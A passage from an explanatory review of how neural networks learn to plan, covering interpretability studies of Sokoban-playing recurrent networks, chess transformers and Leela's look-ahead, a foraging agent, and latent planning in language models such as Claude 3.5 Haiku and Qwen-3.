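The change resembles the effect of overtraining in rats, but nobody tested the agent's response to a devalued outcome. It differs from expert iteration because the planner never improved. The planner already had a perfect model, so the networks could not improve it, and once they could imitate it well enough, planning only added delay.

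The reactive networks probably did not learn their own search by imitating the planner, though Conjecture's post raises that possibility for networks trained on solved examples. The networks were shallow, and the experiments normally used only 20 arrangements of obstacles and goals per environment, few enough to memorise.

### What keeps planning useful

Planning remains worthwhile as long as the agent keeps meeting situations where planning improves on habit by more than the effort it takes. With α at 0.5, and ignoring irreversible mistakes, these are situations where reacting takes more than one and a half times as many actions as the planner's route. Practice removes them one by one. They can last only if new ones keep arriving, the network can't retain what it has learned, or a change of goal makes its stored responses wrong.

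**New situations.** If a tenth of an agent's tasks are always new and its habits fail on them, it should keep planning in about a tenth of its tasks, however long it trains. Some games provide an almost endless supply of new situations. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses where players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. It has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. Thirty people played over five sessions, and the researchers estimated how far ahead they planned by fitting a search model to their moves. The estimate rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though people played faster. The researchers found the same trend among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

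These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they were higher when players had more time per move, as a measure of planning should be. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* similarly describes newcomers as simulating games quickly and not very deeply. Practice probably makes some parts of planning automatic, such as recognising a promising position, which leaves more time to look ahead. Networks that play Sokoban may change in the opposite direction on easy puzzles, where the benefit of extra thinking time fades during training.

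New situations favour planning only if what the planner has learned still applies to them. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on up to 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested it on new ones. Searching with its learned model helped very little. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on only a few mazes, but the agent still did much worse than one trained directly on the new mazes. Its search relied on learned estimates of which moves and positions were good, and these did not carry over to the new mazes.

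**Limited capacity.** A network may be too small to store good responses to every situation, or may forget old ones as it learns new ones. Its uncertainty would then stop falling, or rise again, and a good arbiter should return to planning. Labiosa and Hanna leave this for future work, so it isn't known whether their arbiter would detect the decline. The limit is more likely to matter in larger problems. In Jones's experiments, the training needed for perfect play at Hex increased about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. At that rate, an eleven-by-eleven board would need about 49 times as much training as a nine-by-nine one.

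Changing the goal keeps planning useful only if there are too many different goals for the network to store a habit for each, as with the 1,000 possible goals in the grid example.

The effect of practice in the two-step task fits this condition. Economides and colleagues found that even without a memory task, people who practised for three days relied slightly more on planning on the last two days than on the first. The researchers contrast this with overtraining experiments, where one action keeps earning the same reward. In the two-step task, the structure stayed the same while the rewards kept changing, so people could practise using the structure but couldn't settle on one choice. However, they acknowledge that practised people may have learned shortcuts that look like planning.

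### A planner supplied in advance

Like the agents in the theories of arbitration, Labiosa and Hanna's agent started with a planner, and its world model was perfect. The study therefore shows when an agent should use a planner, but not when training would produce one.

Choosing between planning and habit would be harder for an agent that had to learn its own model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested MuZero's search with and without guidance from its learned policy. Without guidance, the search did much worse with the learned model than with the true one in a pole-balancing task, and failed completely in a lunar landing game and the video game Breakout. The paper suggests that the policy may keep the search away from actions whose results the model predicts badly. If so, a learned planner could be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where planning is most needed. Labiosa and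 Hanna cite earlier work in which learned models generalised better than reactive policies, so planning may still be the better option in those situations. But the arbiter would have to factor in the planner's uncertainty as well as the habit's, as Daw and colleagues' model does.

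## Learned planning in networks that play Sokoban

Networks that learn the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free training start with no planner or world model, unlike Labiosa and Hanna's agent. Yet some of them learn to plan routes for their boxes before pushing any of them. Several teams have studied the internals of these networks, and one has worked out much of how they plan.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the player can no longer finish the level. The standard levels have an eight-by-eight floor, partly filled by walls, with four boxes and four targets.

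On an empty floor of that size, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and moving the walls or targets can change the right move in any of them. A program generates the levels, and researchers test the networks on levels that did not appear in training, so memorised moves are of little use. A general rule such as "push each box towards the nearest target" would carry over to new levels, but it can fail because a push that looks like progress can irreversibly block another box's path.

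### A network without a built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on 900,000 levels. The most successful was a recurrent network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. To update a square, a layer combines that square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using small grids of weights, called *kernels*, that are the same for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries the stored numbers over to the next move.

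Nothing in this design generates moves or compares them. Three of its rivals did have parts modelled on planning methods, and they did worse:

| Network | New levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates futures with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
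| Recurrent network without a spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (shaped like a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (shaped like a dynamic-programming method) | 12% | 56% |

The lowest scores bring to mind the trouble Dong and colleagues had training planner-like layers. Memory alone didn't help much either, as the recurrent network without a spatial layout solved only 74% of levels.

Solving 99% of new levels is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because most ordinary levels evidently don't require a player to work out a plan over several moves and remember it. To find harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC, with one layer and one update per move, and wiped its memory before every move. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels, according to the paper's appendix. The researchers then built a "medium" set from new levels that this network had failed ten times,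 and a "hard" set from levels that a full-sized DRC had also failed.

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the full DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, and the small DRC's was 33.5 points lower. With only 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer even of their training levels. They think a large set contains enough easy levels for a network to learn from before it attempts the hard ones. When levels had seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the full DRC's success rate fell by 3.5% and the small DRC's by 18.5%.

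In the most suggestive experiment, the researchers showed a trained network the starting position for up to ten steps before letting it move. This extra time to compute raised the DRC's success rate on medium levels by about 5%, but it did not help the recurrent network without a spatial layout.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. This definition doesn't specify what the network does with the extra time. A process that is just slow to settle on a stored response would also benefit from extra time.

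### Reading the plan

To find out, two teams trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the next box to leave it would move up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the raw picture of the board did much worse, so the information had to come from the network's own computation.

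When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues watched the routes form gradually, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first ran into a problem. In others, it switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became steadily more accurate over the 15 updates in that time. The researchers also recorded examples of the network planning in levels where walls appeared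 or disappeared during play. These changes alter what an action leads to, so they resemble the tests for goal-directed behaviour, but these were selected examples, not a measured success rate.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the network's plans and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

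| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random patterns | Box takes long route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results varied widely between random patterns, so the comparison is clearest for boxes in the third layer. The levels were also simple. The researchers rotated and reflected 25 original designs of each kind to make 200.

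Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on ordinary hard levels, using edits to try to send a box in a chosen direction at thousands of points in play. The box went that way 49% of the time. The edit tended to fail when the push would have trapped the box, whereas a network that simply carried out whatever its plan contained would have made the push anyway. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 83%. If they stopped editing partway through a poor route, the network usually found a better one and switched to it.

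Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra thinking time. This would be expected if the plans caused the gain, but almost everything about a network improves early in training, so the editing experiments are stronger evidence.

### Walking in circles to gain time

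A trained DRC sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each move loses 0.1 points and delays the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that the network does it to get more updates before committing to a push.

Pacing reduces the agent's expected reward unless it raises the chance of success enough to compensate. The network's training discounted later rewards by 3% per step. Suppose that an agent that starts work immediately has a 60% chance of solving a level, and that solving it is then worth 10. Six steps of pacing would add about 0.56 in penalties and reduce the value of success to 8.3. The agent would gain only if pacing raised its chance of success to at least 79%. That increase is much larger than the average benefit of thinking time, so pacing in every level would be a poor policy, but it could help in levels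 where a hasty push is likely to make the puzzle unsolvable.

Several results support this explanation:

- Most cycles begin within the first five steps. Plans are poorer at those moments than at comparable moments without a cycle, with an F1 score (which counts both missed moves and false alarms) of 51% compared with 68%.
- Plans improve faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.
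- When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The lower that penalty, the more the networks stood still, but the total time they spent in cycles or standing still remained roughly the same.

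Pacing therefore serves the same purpose as a thought action in Hanna and Corrado's theory, even though it consists of ordinary moves. It may be closer to a habit, however. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle did badly, which suggests that the network doesn't track its pacing. The network may pace only because an unfinished plan fails to trigger a push.

The levels that the network solved only with extra thinking time are also consistent with this. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and got stuck later. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

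Most of the benefit of forced thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. On hard levels, the benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly declined. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) also describes the benefit as emerging rapidly and later fading only on easier levels.

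Amortisation may explain the decline. Another explanation, suggested by Taufeeque and colleagues, is that the network gets better at pacing when it needs more time. A network that already takes the time it needs will gain little from being forced to wait, so the decline does not show that it has stopped planning on easier levels.

### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that the plans exist and matter, but not what produces them. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network in *Interpreting learned search*. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned movements. If a "box right"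 channel is strongly active at some square, a box that reaches that square will go right.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover later steps. Once the first box has passed, the second box's direction moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

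A route then develops as follows:

1. *Starting.* The weights that read the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. This creates a stub of a route at each end.
2. *Extending.* Some kernels copy the activity one square further along in the same direction. Different kernels do this forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Others start a turn by passing the activity to a channel for another direction, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.
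3. *Stopping.* Walls and targets add negative activity, which keeps the route from running through an obstacle or past its destination.
4. *Backtracking.* If a route hits a dead end, the same kernels that extended it carry the negative activity back along it. The route fades as far as the last turning, where an alternative can grow.
5. *Competing.* At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest direction wins.
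6. *Acting.* Channels for the player copy the box's route and find a way to the box. A further set picks out the direction at the player's own square and passes it to the output.

The extension kernels amount to a small world model. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. Because the kernels are the same at every square, the network only has to learn this once.

The fifth step can turn a slight difference into a decision. In the trained network, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves is about 0.5, and the average weight to a rival direction is about −0.2. Suppose that "down" has an activity of 1 at some square and "right" has 0.9. If nothing else affected them, the next update would give 0.32 and 0.25, and the one after that would give 0.11 and 0.061. The lead of "down" over "right" would grow from 11% to 80%. In the actual network, other inputs keep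 the winning direction's activity from shrinking as it does in this calculation.

The researchers saw this happen in a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

Researchers tested backtracking by changing the negative activity at dead ends to positive. In one large level, the network then tried to run a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but only 49% for short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative activity in short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

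Another test erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the rate by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained on small grids, and its routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. It failed on zigzag courses larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve courses up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the activity became chaotic on one very large level and the network could no longer backtrack.

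The competition between directions developed early. The weights responsible stayed close to zero for the first 10 million steps of training, then changed quickly. The full pattern was in place by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, though the weights kept growing. The researchers give no comparable figures for the extension kernels, so it isn't clear which developed first. Four more networks with different random starting weights also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition.

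### Does the network estimate the value of its plans?

The full title of the 2025 paper contains the phrase "transition model and value function". The argument for "value function" is that the strength of a route's activity determines whether the route survives. But a value function usually estimates future reward, and one of the paper's own experiments shows that the strength of a route's activity isn't an estimate of future reward.

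The researchers gave the network a level with two routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set its starting activity to represent both routes except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which lost it at least 0.6 points at 0.1 points per step. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network seems to favour whichever route joins up first. This works well in ordinary play because routes grow one square at a time, so shorter ones normally join up first.

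Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) make a smaller claim in the version published at a conference the following year, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They no longer mention a value function in the title or abstract, and they describe the kernels as part of a transition model and the whole process as a "planning-like algorithm". The slides for their talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, refer to "sort of a value function". I think the smaller claim is the right one because, although the network has a way of choosing between routes, nobody has found a place where it stores how much reward each would bring.

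The network produces one estimate of future reward for the whole level, which its training algorithm requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate estimates for different plans and found none. The network probably calculates the overall estimate by counting the squares that the player still has to cross.

### Whether this is search

In 2024 the same team concluded, with low confidence, that the network was not running a learned search, because they had found no sign that it held two plans at once or compared them. The later analysis found evidence of both: the extension kernels generate candidate routes, obstacles weaken the ones that fail, and competition selects from the rest. On that evidence the network does search, though it searches for a clear route for a box and judges routes crudely.

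A network can plan rather than follow habits even if each kernel is just a fixed response to the neighbouring squares, because every search program consists of fixed steps. In a new level, the network uses these steps to put together a route it has never stored, and drops the route if it leads nowhere, before the player has moved.

The search is narrower than the one in a chess program, which keeps track of the whole position after each imagined move. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network plans for each box separately and does not represent the future board as a whole. Some other mechanism must detect routes that would leave another box stranded. It may be among the 21 channels that the researchers could not label, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels. This mechanism is not always reliable. In one level from the 2024 study, the network tried endlessly to put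 two boxes on the same target, an easy mistake when planning for one box at a time.

The researchers don't know what makes the network sometimes switch from one box to a second and then back to the first. Moving the player by a single square can also change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

An ordinary search program can still do better if it has enough time. Guez and colleagues' best network on the hard levels, a nine-layer DRC, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

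### Which conditions made a difference

Sokoban has most of the features that in theory should favour learned search. The levels vary enormously, the rules are simple compared with the right moves, and the network can continue a computation from one step to the next. Few of the experiments changed these features, so the evidence that they produced the search is limited.

Memory between moves is the best-tested possible requirement for planning. A ResNet has no such memory, so it has to start again from the picture of the board at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one and found that a probe could read its planned box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as a probe could read a DRC's. The plan took shape over the early and middle layers. It did not improve from one move to the next, and the network had nothing to gain from pacing. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary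 evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban. A network therefore doesn't seem to need memory between moves to form a plan, although memory lets it keep improving the plan. Nobody has traced the ResNet's mechanism in as much detail as the DRC's, so it could work quite differently.

Repeated updates within a move also seem optional. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRCs with a single update per move, and in others with more than three. On medium levels, Guez and colleagues' nine-layer DRC, which ran through its layers only once per move, learned more slowly than the standard DRC but ended up slightly better, at 94% compared with 91.5%.

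There is little evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues describe early signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Wrong moves can be fatal, but the player can usually retrace its steps, so irreversible pushes like those in Sokoban may not be essential for learning to plan. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

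The spatial layout may have mattered more than any of these. A DRC applies the same kernels at every square, and in Sokoban what happens at a square depends only on nearby squares, so a few small kernels give the network a usable world model. The recurrent network without this layout would have had to learn separately what a push does in each part of the board. It performed far worse and gained nothing from extra time, but no one has probed it for plans, so it might have been planning badly or not at all.

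The number of training levels is the condition that matters most to the theory, but the evidence on it is incomplete. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, but measured only how many levels the networks solved. The teams that examined the networks' internal workings used networks trained on the largest set. Probing the networks trained on fewer levels would show whether path channels disappear with less variety, or whether a DRC learns to extend routes however few levels it sees. Probing a DRC trained on a version of the game in which the player can also pull boxes would show whether path channels depend on moves being irreversible.

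## Evidence from chess, foraging and language models

Chess is less local than Sokoban because pieces such as bishops can attack from the far side of the board. Chess also has an opponent, who makes every second move. The chess networks that researchers have studied learned to imitate the results of a search, whereas the Sokoban networks learned only from reward.

### Strong chess without an outer search

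Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examines many possible continuations before it chooses a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict its estimates directly. They took positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. To play, a network predicts Stockfish's estimate for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

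The table compares the largest network with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 56.1% | 1777 |
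| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

The transformer can't have solved the puzzles from memory, because only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. Its skill is an example of amortisation, because Stockfish did the searching and training stored the results in a form that carries over to new positions. The puzzles therefore show that a fixed amount of arithmetic can come close to the result of a search, but not whether the network looks ahead or recognises patterns, such as a badly protected king, that usually go with a high or low estimate.

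Experiments with the number of layers don't settle this either. A search carried out layer by layer needs depth, and among smaller networks with equal numbers of weights, those with eight layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for those with two. But depth also helps pattern recognition, and going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement.

The network also had a weakness typical of cached values. In an overwhelmingly winning position, it gave several moves almost the same top value, so it could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Its training data assigned a 100% chance of winning to every forced checkmate, however long, so the values did not favor the shortest one. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions.

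The network has been called grandmaster-level because it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify this label, since the same network rated only 2299 against other programs and nobody has tested networks of this kind at the slow pace of classical tournaments.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

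*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a network looks ahead by examining Leela's policy network with its outer search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. It had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

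The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has foreseen the rook move.

They then used *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both boards and copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered board into the run on the original. If this made the correct move less likely, the numbers for that square must have influenced the network's choice.

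Patching the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would cut it only to about 37%.

The researchers also traced how this information travels. A transformer moves information between positions through components called *attention heads*, and one head often carried it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

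These interventions are good evidence that the network represents its own later move and uses it to choose the first one. They don't yet show that the network searches, because a search would have to compare alternatives and Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. They also deliberately chose hard puzzles, so the network may rely on simpler methods in most positions.

### Does the network compare lines of play?

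Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a chess network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles where the network was split between two good first moves. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made the first move of the other line more likely. This effect is consistent with a network that compares the two lines.

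Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe decoded the seventh poorly. The network's methods varied with the type of position. One attention head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it did not. The heads also responded to patterns in which moves landed on the same square. Cruz therefore couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of a newer Leela network into *features*, patterns that each respond to something specific, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two top-rated moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared on both lists, and the share fell to 1.6% when the network rated one move far above the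 other.

In one position, the network gave a 29% probability to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate. The researchers copied the feature for a rook's defence onto the square where the queen would land, and the probability fell to 9%. The network's assessment of the move therefore depended on whether the opponent could defend against it, as it should in a search.

Leela's network assesses each candidate move separately, as a search would need to, but this may partly come from the network's design. Its output stage scores each move from the numbers on the squares where the move starts and ends, so a network full of simple heuristics might also assess moves separately. Together, the studies provide good evidence for look-ahead and weaker evidence for search. Taufeeque and colleagues traced a complete procedure for Sokoban, but nobody has done this for Leela's network.

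### When later layers overrule look-ahead

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activity of each layer of Leela's network into the output stage to see which move it would produce at that point. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer produced the correct move but the final output was a different one.

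The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Preferences for safe play grew stronger in the late layers. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same adjustment on a general set of 10,000, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

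The network can represent the right answer without acting on it, just as an overtrained rat can know what a lever produces without acting on that knowledge. So a wrong move doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead, and evidence of look-ahead inside it isn't enough to predict its move.

Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and an average of 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move. The training objective was therefore not at fault, since training would have corrected the network if such positions had come up. Most likely, caution works well in ordinary positions, and the network carries it over to rare ones where it doesn't.

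Miłosz and colleagues tested whether learning from results would help by taking a Leela network that had learned to imitate search and training it further on games against itself, without any search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the correct move was already its second choice. The further training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given less than about a 5% probability. Reward seems to have promoted moves that the network had nearly chosen, with little sign that it taught the network to find new ones.

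### Changing the set-up and the goal of chess

A planner should cope with an unfamiliar starting position better than a player who relies on stored responses. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it came fifth, although more than 99% of its moves were legal.

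The transformer had evidently learned the rules in a general form, but its strategy depended more on familiar positions than Stockfish's did. Against opponents on a public chess site, many of them human, the transformer's rating was almost the same in both games. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle handicaps both sides.

They also tested the transformer on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. It came last against versions of a related program that has the rules of Horde built in. Chess960 is a fairer test of goal-directed behaviour, because the goal stays the same and the new position is visible on the board. In Horde the goal changed, and the frozen network, like the CoinRun agent, had no way to learn the new one.

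### Planning and memory in a foraging agent

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, an agent in ForageWorld sees a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 arena, so it has to remember where it found food and water. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, designed this environment to resemble the life of a foraging animal. A program generates a new arena for every episode. Food runs out where the agent has eaten and returns later, predators appear near the food, and the agent must sleep to recover energy. It earns the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

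The main agent was a recurrent network of 512 units that learned by a model-free algorithm. In a new arena, it first walked outwards in widening loops, then began returning to known food patches by direct routes. The researchers analysed its choice of patch 50 steps before each meal. It favoured patches that it had visited more recently and where it had seen more food and met fewer predators. A network without memory did much worse at the task.

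These choices depend on what the agent experienced earlier in the episode, but they don't require planning. A stored rule such as "avoid places where a predator appeared" would produce some of them if the agent remembers those places.

A simple decoder reading the network's internal activity could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline calculated from the average distance it travels. This is weaker evidence than that from Sokoban, because an agent that regularly walks from a lake to the nearest food is predictable even if it never represents a route. The decoder may rely only on information about where the agent is now and what it usually does there. Editing the predicted route, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, would help to show whether the agent uses one.

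Besides rewarding the agent, the researchers trained it to report its position relative to where it started. When they removed this extra objective, the decoder did no better than the baseline, and the agent did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The study shows that memory and a little navigation training can produce flexible foraging, but it is not good evidence that reward alone leads an agent to plan its routes.

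### Choosing a word before writing the line

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token in a *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. The model might plan within these passes, where a reader can't see the planning, or write out its reasoning before it answers.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of hidden planning in 2025. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes their example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and also shaped the words leading up to it. When the Anthropic researchers intervened on such features, both the last word and the earlier part of the line changed. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written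 the line to lead up to it. Comparing several possible lines before choosing one would be a further step.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning within a model. The first, *forward planning*, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also causes the model to prepare for that word. They tested both in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

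One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold made it more likely, even in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that often failed. In a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left, but didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

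The results were mostly negative for rhyming couplets, which need a longer plan. The largest of these models rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually started the second line without preparing for a particular word, then attended to the end of the first line when the second was nearly finished. By changing the features for the rhyme, the researchers made it use a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But when they removed the last word of the altered line, the model was no more likely to complete that line with the new rhyme than it was to complete the original line with the new rhyme. The earlier words in the altered line had not been chosen to fit the new ending, so the model planned forward but not backward.

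### Size is not enough

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models on the same kind of poem. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In every family, the probes worked better in larger models. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

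The researchers then patched in activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line as they wrote, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. In Gemma, five attention heads moved most of the rhyme information.

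Larger models are therefore more likely to hold information about a later word, but size alone doesn't determine whether they use it. Even the Gemma result is modest, since the main test used only five pairs of poems. The test also measured whether the rhyming sound changed, so the model could have been carrying the sound forward without having chosen a word. The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger ones now in use.

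### Failures to learn search from examples

Two studies from 2024 gave reasons to doubt that imitating text would teach a network to plan. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan used a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from the centre. The network had to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm.

The only difficult step is the first, when the network must work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each point has just one next point, which the network can look up in the list of connections. In standard training, called *teacher forcing*, the network sees the correct path so far and predicts the next point. It therefore learns the easy lookup at almost every step and gets little help learning the first choice, which requires planning. With five arms, it chooses the right one about a fifth of the time.

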